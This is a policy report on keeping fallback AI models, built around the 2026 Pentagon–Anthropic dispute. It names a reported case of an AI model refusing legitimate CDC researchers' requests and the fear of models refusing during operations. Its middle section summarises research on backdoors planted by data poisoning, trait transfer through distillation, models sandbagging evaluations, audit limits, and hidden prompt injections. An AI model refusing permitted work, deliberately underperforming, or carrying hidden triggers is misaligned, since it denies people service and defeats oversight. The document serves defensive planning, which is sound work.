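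The transition was possible because Claude kept working throughout. Anthropic cannot reach, alter or switch off a model once it is running on the department's systems, as the government eventually accepted in court, so the department could use its existing primary system as the fallback while it prepared a new one. Customers who lost Fable 5 overnight in June had no transition period. If the Defense Department had lost Claude that suddenly in March, it might have had no replacement for some of its work. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that Davies's first memo allowed exemptions for critical activities where "no viable alternative exists".

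### The department's case

The department argued that it must be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose. In a statement that Fortune (2026) reported on 6 March, it said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

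Officials feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Their evidence included a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some researchers' requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Michael also warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off mid-operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued instead that the company might supply a sabotaged update, which raises the harder question of whether tests can reveal deliberately hidden behaviour.

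If the fear of refusal is justified, it is a strong reason to keep a second model running. A commander whose model refuses a request during an operation needs another system within minutes, and designating the supplier a risk does not provide one. The second model would also need testing for refusals. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings users cannot inspect.

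### Anthropic's case

Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said the limits covered broad areas of use rather than operational decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. The limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see what the department asked Claude to do. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

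If he is right about reliability, a rival's willingness to permit autonomous weapons does not make its model fit for them. The department would need to test the model for that specific use, and people would have to keep making the decisions if no model passed. Having a substitute ready also matters more when a supplier states its limits early. The department had known since the autumn that Anthropic was resisting some uses, so it could have begun preparing another model for those uses months before the break.

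The two sides disagree about how much work the limits affected. Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had insisted on prohibiting only two uses. On Michael's account, the department needed a substitute for much of its ordinary military work, rather than mainly for uses that Anthropic considered unsafe for any current model to handle alone, as the court's account implies.

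### Two rulings and a designation still in force

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, but left the department free to choose other suppliers. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers risks from "any person", not only an "adversary". The majority held that the department's fear of refusals was reasonable even if Anthropic meant no harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

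On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The second designation remains in force. Contractors do not have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq, so a firm could receive that instruction before it has a substitute ready.

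### Several suppliers but one approved model

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department "had many other vendors to choose from". Michael later described a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders realised they might depend on one software provider "without another alternative". Both statements can be true, because other companies were willing to supply models but only Claude was in place on classified networks.

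A contract therefore lets a customer start building a fallback. By NIST's readiness grades, a model with a contract but no approval for the network would not even count as a cold site, because nobody could lawfully install it there. A model counts as a fallback for a task only if it is approved on that task's network, connected to the data and recently tested on the task. Public accounts suggest that in February the department had no such fallback for its classified work.

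Having other suppliers eventually helped. The department signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI during the dispute, and people familiar with its AI use told the BBC that some military departments had adopted OpenAI's tools more widely in recent months. Maven was already sending data to other language models besides Claude, which may have made the change easier.

The department could have the same dispute with a replacement supplier. OpenAI first accepted the department's terms, then hastily added limits on surveillance after its staff and the public objected, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. National Law Review notes that the appeals court's broad reading could apply to any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with operational needs. If the department rejects such limits on principle, it might have to exclude its back-up model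 for the same reason as its primary one.

### What procurement rules cover

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services. The provision could prevent another dispute like the one with Anthropic, but it does not protect against outages, faulty updates or a supplier leaving the market.

GSA issued a contract clause for large language models on 28 September, and it applies to new solicitations from 19 October. It covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and receives or produces government data. Contractors keep ownership of their underlying models, while the government keeps broad rights over its data and custom developments, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). This should make it easier for an agency changing suppliers to take its records and custom software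 with it. The clause also sets requirements for data protection, incident reporting, subcontractors and performance, but Legal 500 does not list a duty to keep a second model ready.

Data rights would have solved only part of the problem in Maven. Even if the department had owned every prompt and workflow, it would still have needed another approved model to run them on.

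## Experiments on whether a second model can be trusted to take over

The US government fears that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update. The same fear could apply to any replacement model, and ordinary tests may not rule out sabotage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to train this behavior out of the models failed. An office that approved such a model in 2023 would have seen only normal code until 2024.

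A back-up model can also fail without sabotage, by making the same mistakes as the model it replaces. Researchers have mostly studied hidden behaviour and shared mistakes separately, but anyone choosing a back-up needs both sets of results.

### Planting a hidden trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data, which means adding malicious documents to the text the model learns from. Developers collect much of this text from the public web, so the attacker may only have to publish the documents there.

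Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be impractical for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The team scattered through this text 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

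One hundred poisoned documents did not create the backdoor, but 250 did in models of every size tested, even though they made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The team also poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and again the result depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the data.

Gibberish is easy to notice, and 13 billion parameters is small compared with today's leading models. The team also found that a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened with further training on clean text. A developer's later training might therefore gradually remove some backdoors.

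In a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more dangerous behaviour would survive a complete training process. They poisoned at most 0.1 percent of the text used to pretrain three small models, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poisoning was meant to make the agent respond to a trigger by running a command chosen by the attacker. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, did so at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts with one kind of trigger and on 10.5 percent with another. The last stages of clean training changed these rates little. The attack worked better on larger models, as the smallest reached only 13.1 percent with the more effective trigger.

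Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command. At the largest size, they scored 58.5 percent on tests of general ability, compared with 58.3 percent for a clean model. A benefits office that tests a candidate back-up on a thousand past claims will therefore learn whether it can sort claims, but not whether it responds to a trigger that none of those claims contains.

Developers also train their models on much of the same public text, so one set of web pages could plant the same trigger in a primary model and in a rival company's back-up. This is an inference from the experiments, not one of their results. If it is right, a contract with a second supplier would not protect against this kind of attack.

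### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An office might build a cheap back-up by training a small model on the primary model's past answers. Developers use a similar method, called distillation, to make cheaper versions of their own models. Alex Cloud and colleagues found that distillation can also pass on traits that aren't apparent in the answers, an effect they named subliminal learning.

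Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told GPT-4.1, the teacher, to have a favourite animal or tree and had it write only numbers. They then trained a student model on those numbers. When prompted, the student mentioned the teacher's favourite over 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for students whose teacher had no favourite. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

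Besides teachers that liked owls, the team used teachers that gave malicious answers. Students trained on those teachers' numbers also gave harmful answers, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that meaningful references had slipped through the filter, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not tell better than chance which trait they went with.

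Researchers have since disagreed about how general the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of changing all the model's parameters. In their tests the effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and vanished when they trained the whole model. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the comparison but tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, separately for each size of add-on. The effect no longer peaked at medium sizes and was instead stronger with smaller add-ons. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student named the cat as its favourite 87 percent of the time with the smallest add-on and 3 percent of the time when they trained the whole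 model. Training the whole model could also pass on the preference, but it took far more data.

The later result matters more for a back-up because an office with few processors would probably use a small add-on, and the transfer is strongest with small add-ons.

Starting from a different model gives considerable protection. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between models with different bases. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compares two variants of one open model, one tuned to follow instructions and the other to reason at length. The internal pattern associated with a trait in one variant helped predict what the other wrote when given the same trait, but this did not hold between model families. Retuning a model therefore does not make it independent of other variants of the same model.

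The protection is weaker when the training data are ordinary writing. In an experiment Feng and colleagues call phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference answers everyday instructions, and researchers delete every answer that refers to the preference. A different model trained on the remaining answers can still acquire the preference. Other researchers attribute this to faint traces in the wording, which people and AI judges can often find by reading the data. The office would train the student on the primary model's decisions on claims, and a student of any ancestry would also copy the ordinary errors in those decisions.

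### What an audit can find

An organisation can have a model audited for hidden behaviour before relying on it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well such audits work. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary chat, and in 58.0 percent with the best extra tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts.

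These averages combine results that varied widely with how the model was trained. When a model had acquired its behaviour from documents describing that behaviour, the investigator succeeded more than 80 percent of the time with the best tool. When the model had learned from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confessing, the tool's advantage largely disappeared. Real auditors do not know which kind of model they are examining, or whether there is anything to find. This investigator knew there was, so its success rate does not indicate how often an audit would accuse a clean model.

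Audits work best on behaviour that shows up often. IAPS's *AI Integrity*, a summary by a US policy institute, rates systematic political bias as relatively easy to detect for this reason. Behaviour set off by a rare trigger is much harder to detect. If the trigger appears in one claim in a million, an auditor who tests 10,000 randomly chosen claims has about a 1 percent chance of finding it.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) offers a possible way round this. A small amount of extra training on a fixed set of examples exposed hidden behaviours, even though the auditors did not know the triggers. The method has worked in controlled settings, but its developers say they still need to compare it with other kinds of audit.

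Auditors' access to the model also matters. The Foundation for American Innovation recounts an experiment in which auditors who had the model's parameters and training data found a planted goal, but a team that could only question the model did not. In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, however, varied questioning helped more than tools for looking inside the model. The two results may be compatible, because the successful auditors in the earlier experiment also had the training data, and the AI investigator in the Sheshadri tests sometimes failed to use good evidence. An office that rents a model through an API usually has neither the parameters nor the training data.

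The clean test scores of the backdoored agents support the think tank IFP's description of tampering as "difficult to impossible to detect" when triggers are rare, but that description seems too pessimistic for behaviour that appears in many answers. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) concludes that failing to find a problem does not prove there is none.

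A government's evaluators may also have a conflict of interest. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the American bodies able to evaluate leading models all belong to the executive branch, which might benefit from a model with a hidden loyalty to it. It proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress. An agency that selects and audits both its primary model and its back-up has a similar conflict on a smaller scale.

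### Criteria for a trusted back-up

An audit cannot show that a back-up model lacks the fault an organisation fears, so the organisation needs other evidence. The experiments point to four kinds: a known training history, an ancestry separate from the primary model's, abilities too limited to pose particular dangers, and a long record of use.

Knowing a model's training history matters because poisoned documents may not affect its ordinary performance. IAPS recommends auditable records of which data a developer used and where they came from, along with tamper-proof logs and strict access controls. If someone discovers a poisoned source, the developer can then check whether the back-up was trained on it, though even a complete record would not by itself expose 250 bad documents among millions. According to IAPS, a security researcher working alone planted a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek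 R1 by placing text in public code repositories. Anyone who kept R1 as a back-up would have wanted to know whether their primary model was trained on the same repositories, which they could not learn from a model's downloaded parameters.

Separate ancestry means that the back-up does not share a base with the primary model and has not been trained on the primary's outputs. The trait-transfer experiments are good evidence for avoiding a shared base. Ruling out training on the primary's outputs is harder, because developers now use models to write training data, filter it and grade other models' answers. An older model cannot have learned from one that did not yet exist, but the newer model may have learned from the older one, so a fault that began in the older model could be in both.

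Evaluators can rule out a specific danger if a model lacks the ability to cause it, even if they cannot predict how the model would behave. They could not rule out the danger that prompted the June order for Opus 4.8 in this way, because it could find and exploit the same software flaws as Fable 5, but they might be able to rule out other dangers. They could rule it out for a model that reliably failed at such work, provided they had tried hard to draw out the ability. Apollo Research notes that some models have deliberately underperformed in evaluations.

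Using a weak model as the back-up, however, does not protect against harm that takes little skill. The smallest backdoored agent that Hu and colleagues built had only 600 million parameters and still sometimes ran the attacker's command. A claims-sorting model needs very little ability to mark a claim urgent whenever a certain name appears on it. It therefore helps to limit what the back-up can do as well as what it knows. If the office's software accepts only the words "urgent", "routine" and "incomplete" from the model, a backdoored one can still missort claims but cannot run commands. Engineers can go further and make the fallback simple enough to verify in full, as they have for some flight controllers.

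A long record of use reveals faults that occur often in the conditions the model has encountered. Suppose the office checks a million sorted claims and finds no serious error. The true error rate could still be as high as about three in a million, by a standard statistical rule, and that limit holds only if future claims resemble past ones. Such a rate may be far too high for systems on which lives depend. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability such software needs.

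A model's track record also applies only to the set-up that produced it. Nief and colleagues trained a model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, while giving the model being trained a particular standing instruction. It then mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers to the test questions when given the same instruction, but in 0.9 percent when given a different one. Someone who had used the model for years with the second instruction would have had no hint of the trait.

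A back-up model's record must also include checks on its answers, or it shows only that the model was running. Apollo Research advises defence agencies to begin trials with low-stakes work and move gradually to higher stakes. An office could similarly build a record for its back-up by giving it some routine claims each week and having staff check a sample of the results.

A model does not meet any of these criteria just by being old. A three-year-old model may have no record of its training data, may be the base from which the developer built the primary model, may have the ability that causes concern, and may have spent most of the three years in storage. Maintaining it and keeping it resistant to newer attacks are also problems. Age helps only when a model's training ended before an attack began, because the model then cannot contain the result of that attack. Proving this requires dates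 for the training data and every later update; the release date is not enough.

### Programs that failed together

Long before language models, engineers hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, the computer runs all the versions at once, and a voting program accepts the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, most of them are very unlikely to fail on the same input.

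*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

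Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when only about 127 would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

Pairs of programs differed greatly in how often they failed together. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from Irvine failed on every one of those cases. By chance, they would have shared less than one failure on average. But 126 of the 162 pairs with one program from each university never failed together, in some cases because one program had no failures. An organisation can therefore learn little from an average over many systems about how often the two it intends to use will fail together.

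The students had been told not to discuss the work, and the shared faults did not come from one campus. Some parts of the problem were harder than others. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which fails when the computer rounds its numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misstated their work. They had tested one small application and had originally argued only that several versions might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that they were useless. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* likewise says the benefit depends on how far design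 faults cause independent failures.

N-version programming has attracted new interest because AI has made it cheap to write many versions of a program, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). But if one model writes all the versions, they may have more in common than the students' programs did.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, given to 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On a second set, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, against about 13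 percent by chance.

Choosing models from different companies made surprisingly little difference to how often they shared errors. After allowing for the models' accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on the first set, and 7 points more often on the second. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

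One pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An organisation that wants to check whether its own two models are related could run the same comparison. A match this close would not prove that they are related, but it would be a good reason to ask both suppliers.

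Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants, and each interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3 percent. Similarly, if one model wrongly rejects a person's benefit claim, a second model asked to review the claim might wrongly reject it too.

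Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure of similarity. Two good models agree most of the time because both are usually right. If each is right 90 percent of the time and they are independent, they will agree on at least 81 percent of questions. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the agreement observed, then divides by the largest possible difference. The result is 0 for independent models and rises towards 1 as they become more alike. It also accounts for the probability each model gives to every possible answer. By this measure, models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

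In the same experiments, Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers. The graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model, for example, judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a more capable Llama model 67 percent. An office that lets its primary model grade candidate back-ups will therefore tend to pick one that shares the primary's mistakes.

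Newer models have largely replaced the ones tested in both studies. Both found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, so their results give no reason to expect the mistakes of today's models to be more independent.

### The cost of shared failures

A simple formula shows how much shared failures matter. Suppose that each of two systems fails with probability p, and that a share b of its failures comes from causes common to both. A common cause then disables both systems with probability bp. Each system also fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − b)p, and these separate failures coincide only by chance. The probability that both fail is therefore about

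bp + ((1 − b)p)²

Suppose the benefits office has two models that each missort 1 percent of its 10,000 daily claims, so p is 0.01.

| Share of failures in common (b) | Probability that both fail | Claims both models missort each day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 30 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

If the two models share 30 percent of their failures, they fail together about 30 times as often as independent models would. Sharing even 1 percent doubles the risk of joint failure. This ratio rises as the models become more accurate. If each missorted only one claim in a thousand, a 30 percent share would make joint failures about 300 times as common as they would be with independent models, although there would be fewer of them in total.

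The 60 percent agreement found by Kim and colleagues cannot be used as b in the formula, because b is how often the second model fails when the first one does. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and measured how often the wrong answers matched. Suppose two models each missort 100 claims and have only one of these in common, to which they give the same wrong label. Their agreement rate is 100 percent, but b is close to zero. If they instead have 90 of their 100 missorted claims in common and always give them different wrong labels, their agreement rate is zero and b is about 0.9. The measure used by Goel and colleagues also differs from b, because it includes agreement on right answers and the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

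An office can use the agreement rate to estimate how many joint errors it would catch by comparing the two models' outputs. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two programs side by side and turned the signals red if their outputs differed. Such a comparison catches a joint error only when the two wrong answers differ. If the office's models both missorted the same 30 claims a day and gave the same wrong label 60 percent of the time, the comparison would flag 12 of those claims and miss the other 18.

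An office can estimate b by running both models on claims that staff have already sorted correctly. With 10,000 such claims and an error rate of 1 percent, the primary model would make about 100 errors. If the back-up got 30 of the same claims wrong, b would be about 0.3. This does not work for very rare failures, because there are too few to count. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must be extremely reliable.

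### Whether a correlated back-up still helps in an outage

In *AI in Government*, the blogger prue (2025) argues that governments should use a more varied set of systems, pointing out that rival models share basic designs, overlapping training data and mostly the same make of chip. A manager might reply that the most common failure is an outage. A back-up will still answer when the primary model's servers are down, even if it shares all of that model's mistakes.

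This reply is largely right, because a pair of models can have a different b for each kind of failure. For two copies of the same model in data centres with nothing in common, b would be close to 1 for wrong answers and close to 0 for outages. Suppose the primary model is unavailable 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and the back-up is equally reliable. If their outages are independent, the office will be without both for less than an hour a year. If 30 percent of outages are shared, it will be without both for about 27 hours, still less than a third of the downtime without a back-up. While the back-up runs, the office will make much the same mistakes as on any other day. The overlapping failures of 3 September 2026 show that AI companies can be down at the same time, but a single morning is not enough to estimate how often.

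The argument does not extend to failures in which the primary model keeps answering. If the office discovers that someone has tampered with its model and switches to a closely related one, the replacement may have the same fault, and the office may stop looking for it. A back-up can also have a fault that the primary lacks. An attacker who had planted a trigger in the back-up alone would only need to knock the primary offline to use it.

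An office can still keep such a model if it approves the model only for outages and leaves it switched off whenever anyone suspects the primary model's answers, even if the backup could handle the full workload.

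## Keeping an older model usable after its replacement

A back-up approved only for outages is useless if its supplier stops running it before one occurs. Developers retire older models to free capacity for new ones. Based on the dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the Claude models retired in 2026 had lasted between one year and a little over two.

### How long a hosted model lasts

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that subscribers would lose GPT-5.5 on 14 October. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* explains that this applied to subscriptions to ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex. Organisations whose software called the model through the API could keep using it, and as of mid-November OpenAI had not added it to its list of planned API shutdowns. A benefits office would therefore have lost the model if its staff pasted claims into ChatGPT, but not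 if its own software called the API.

Even before a model's retirement date, a subscription may not guarantee which model answers. In the OpenAI forum post *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, ShaggyBeats complained that a ChatGPT setting had moved to a newer model without warning. The model can also change in the API, where the name "chat-latest" points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. An office that wants a particular back-up has to request a fixed version by name.

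API access also ends, but later. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and OpenAI assured customers in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would stay in the API. In October, OpenAI scheduled the model's API shutdown for 14 January 2027, eleven months after it left ChatGPT. For GPT-5.1 the gap is nearly thirteen months. If GPT-5.5 follows the same pattern, it will leave the API in the autumn of 2027, though two cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

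OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement. Specialised variants get three months, and preview models may get as little as two weeks. GPT-4o got three months, and OpenAI's list gives no reason. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice and publishes the earliest date it might retire each current model, usually a year after release. For Opus 4.8, which many customers fell back on in June, that date is 28 May 2027. Haiku 4.5, which seemed to keep working on 3 September, passed its earliest date on 15 October, so an office that relies on it can count on only 60 days' notice.

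These notice periods matter because preparing a new back-up takes time. If an office needs 90 days to choose, connect and test one, 60 days' notice leaves it without a back-up for a month unless it starts preparing before the notice arrives.

The office might also miss the notice. Both companies email customers who are actively using a model, and a back-up that has received no requests for months may not count as active use. ShaggyBeats mentioned that OpenAI's emails went to a promotions folder. Requests to a retired model fail, so the office could first learn of the retirement from an error message on the day of the switch-over. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can read, so an office can have a small program check them every morning. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's managed version need to check those companies' dates instead.

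### Why stored weights are not a service

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (trained parameters) of every model it has publicly released. The promise, set out in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), also covers models that the company uses significantly in-house from then on, and lasts at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's reasons include research, users' attachment to particular models and the possible welfare of the models themselves, but not continuity of essential services. Anthropic did not promise to run the old models for customers.

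Anthropic has since done so for one model, Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chatbot and, on request, to API customers. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* makes no such promise for other models. Customers cannot download the preserved weights, so they would still depend on Anthropic surviving and being willing to run them.

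Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them rise roughly in proportion to their number. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* questioned this, since OpenAI seemed to manage with about a hundred models in its API. The discussion also considered running an old model once a month, which would need little computing, although reinstalling the software it depends on could add to the cost. A monthly run would be enough for research but not for a hospital that needs an answer within a minute. OpenAI says some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by buying dedicated capacity, which they have to negotiate with the sales team.

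### What a restart requires

An organisation needs more than the weights to get a stored model working again. With a hosted model, the supplier looks after the weights, the software that runs them and the processors, and the customer has to keep the rest. An organisation that runs an open-weight model in-house has to keep everything in the table.

| What to keep | How it can fail while nobody is using it |
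|---|---|
| Weights, with a checksum | The storage decays or somebody alters the file |
| Software that runs the weights | Security updates change it, or a new version drops support for the model |
| Suitable processors | The organisation replaces them or gives them other work |
| Prompts and tool connections | The supplier closes the service that stores or connects them |
| Access credentials | Keys expire, or a spending limit is too low for the full load |
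| A fixed test set with known answers | The supplier closes the service that stores it |
| Staff who know the system | They leave or forget |

A checksum is a short number calculated from the whole model file. If even one parameter changes, the number almost certainly changes too, so staff can confirm that they are loading the file they approved. They should store the checksum somewhere else, because an intruder who can replace the file could also replace a checksum kept beside it. A matching checksum does not rule out a backdoor that was already in the file when staff approved it.

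Several of the failures in the table happened to OpenAI's customers in 2026. On 26 August the company shut down its Assistants API, which many applications used to connect models to tools. It scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts and its platform for running tests to close on 30 November. An office that had kept its prompts and test claims only on OpenAI's servers would have had to copy them out before then, even if its model was staying. In September OpenAI also let administrators set a maximum lifetime for new API keys. Limiting a key's lifetime is good security practice, but a key created for a back-up could expire without anyone noticing.

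Some organisations fine-tune a model by training it further on their own cases. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model along with the model it was built on. Since July, it has also barred organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days from creating new ones, and in January 2027 it will bar the remaining customers too. An office that left its fine-tuned back-up unused over the spring would therefore have been unable to retrain it when the benefit rules changed.

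### How an older model ages

A model's weights do not degrade, but the conditions around it change while its knowledge stops at a fixed date. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists a knowledge cutoff of 16 February 2026 for a model released on 9 July, so the model's knowledge was almost five months out of date at release. If a benefit rule changed on 1 March, the training data would cover only the old rule. The office can put the current rules into the prompt, which works as long as somebody updates the back-up's prompt whenever they update the primary's.

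An office should also keep a separate, tested prompt for its back-up model, because upgrades can change the live prompt. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* advises customers to change the model's name first and then make the smallest prompt edits that fix any problems, such as answers that are too long or no longer follow a strict format. After a few upgrades, the live prompt suits the newest model and may not have been tested on the old one.

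Changes to the interface can disable a back-up model that nobody has changed. Many applications set a model's "temperature", which controls how much its answers to the same request vary. GPT-6 Astra does not accept custom temperatures, and it can use tools only through OpenAI's newer interface. Anthropic removed the setting for every model in the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. Suppose the office keeps Opus 4.6 as its back-up, with the temperature set low so that tests are repeatable. This works on the earlier API version, but if engineers move all the office's software to the new version for the primary model, every request to the back-up will return an error.

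Older models may also be easier to attack. Anthropic labels a model "legacy" when it will get no further updates, but attackers can keep experimenting on it for as long as it runs. A protection added to a newer model, such as Fable 5's July classifier, does not automatically extend to older ones. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced monitoring that checks an agent's work for signs of misbehaviour and can stop a conversation. An office that falls back to an older model when it suspects an attack may lose such monitoring.

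The difference between the models can widen when an attacker tries repeatedly. Suppose a malicious instruction hidden in a claim works 2 percent of the time on the new model and 10 percent of the time on the old one. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts has an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once against the new model and a 65 percent chance against the old one. The office should therefore run the same attacks on both models, with the same number of attempts and the filters each would have in live use.

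A newer model is not always better. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came out on 22 September with a fault that made them worse at understanding images. OpenAI fixed it three days later and advised customers who use images to rerun their tests. An office that switched on the first day and used the model to read scanned forms would have had good reason to keep the previous model running for at least a few weeks.

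### A maintenance cycle

Most of these problems show up quickly if the back-up does some work every day. The office can copy a share of its live claims to the back-up and record its answers without acting on them. If the office copies 5 percent of its 10,000 daily claims, the back-up will sort 500 a day. If the two models normally disagree on 2 percent of claims, staff will see about ten disagreements a day and can check them all. A rise to 25 would be far outside normal variation and would mean that one of the models, or the claims, had changed. Staff should also check a few claims on which the models agree, since both may make the same mistake.

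Copying live cases to the back-up reduces claimants' privacy. If the back-up comes from a second supplier, two companies receive claimants' details even when the main model is working. Joanna Chen, security chief at the password-manager company Dashlane, says in IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* that organisations need to know what data is going where and to whom. An office could remove names before copying, provided it checks that the back-up still sorts claims correctly without them.

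As a scheduled test, the back-up sorts a fixed set of claims with known answers every month and after any change to the software. If its score changes, something in the set-up has changed. The fixed set gradually goes out of date as the law changes, so the office also needs a second set, which staff revise whenever the rules change, to check that the back-up's answers are still right.

Neither of these exercises shows that the back-up can handle the full workload. Since September, OpenAI's API has returned a specific error to customers whose traffic rises too quickly, and a jump from 500 claims a day to 10,000 could trigger it. Customers can also set a monthly spending limit, after which requests fail, and a limit that is generous for testing might last only a day or two in a real switch-over. Staff should therefore run a drill like the one Ticong recommends, but with a whole day's claims,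 perhaps every three months. They should time the switch and then practise going back.

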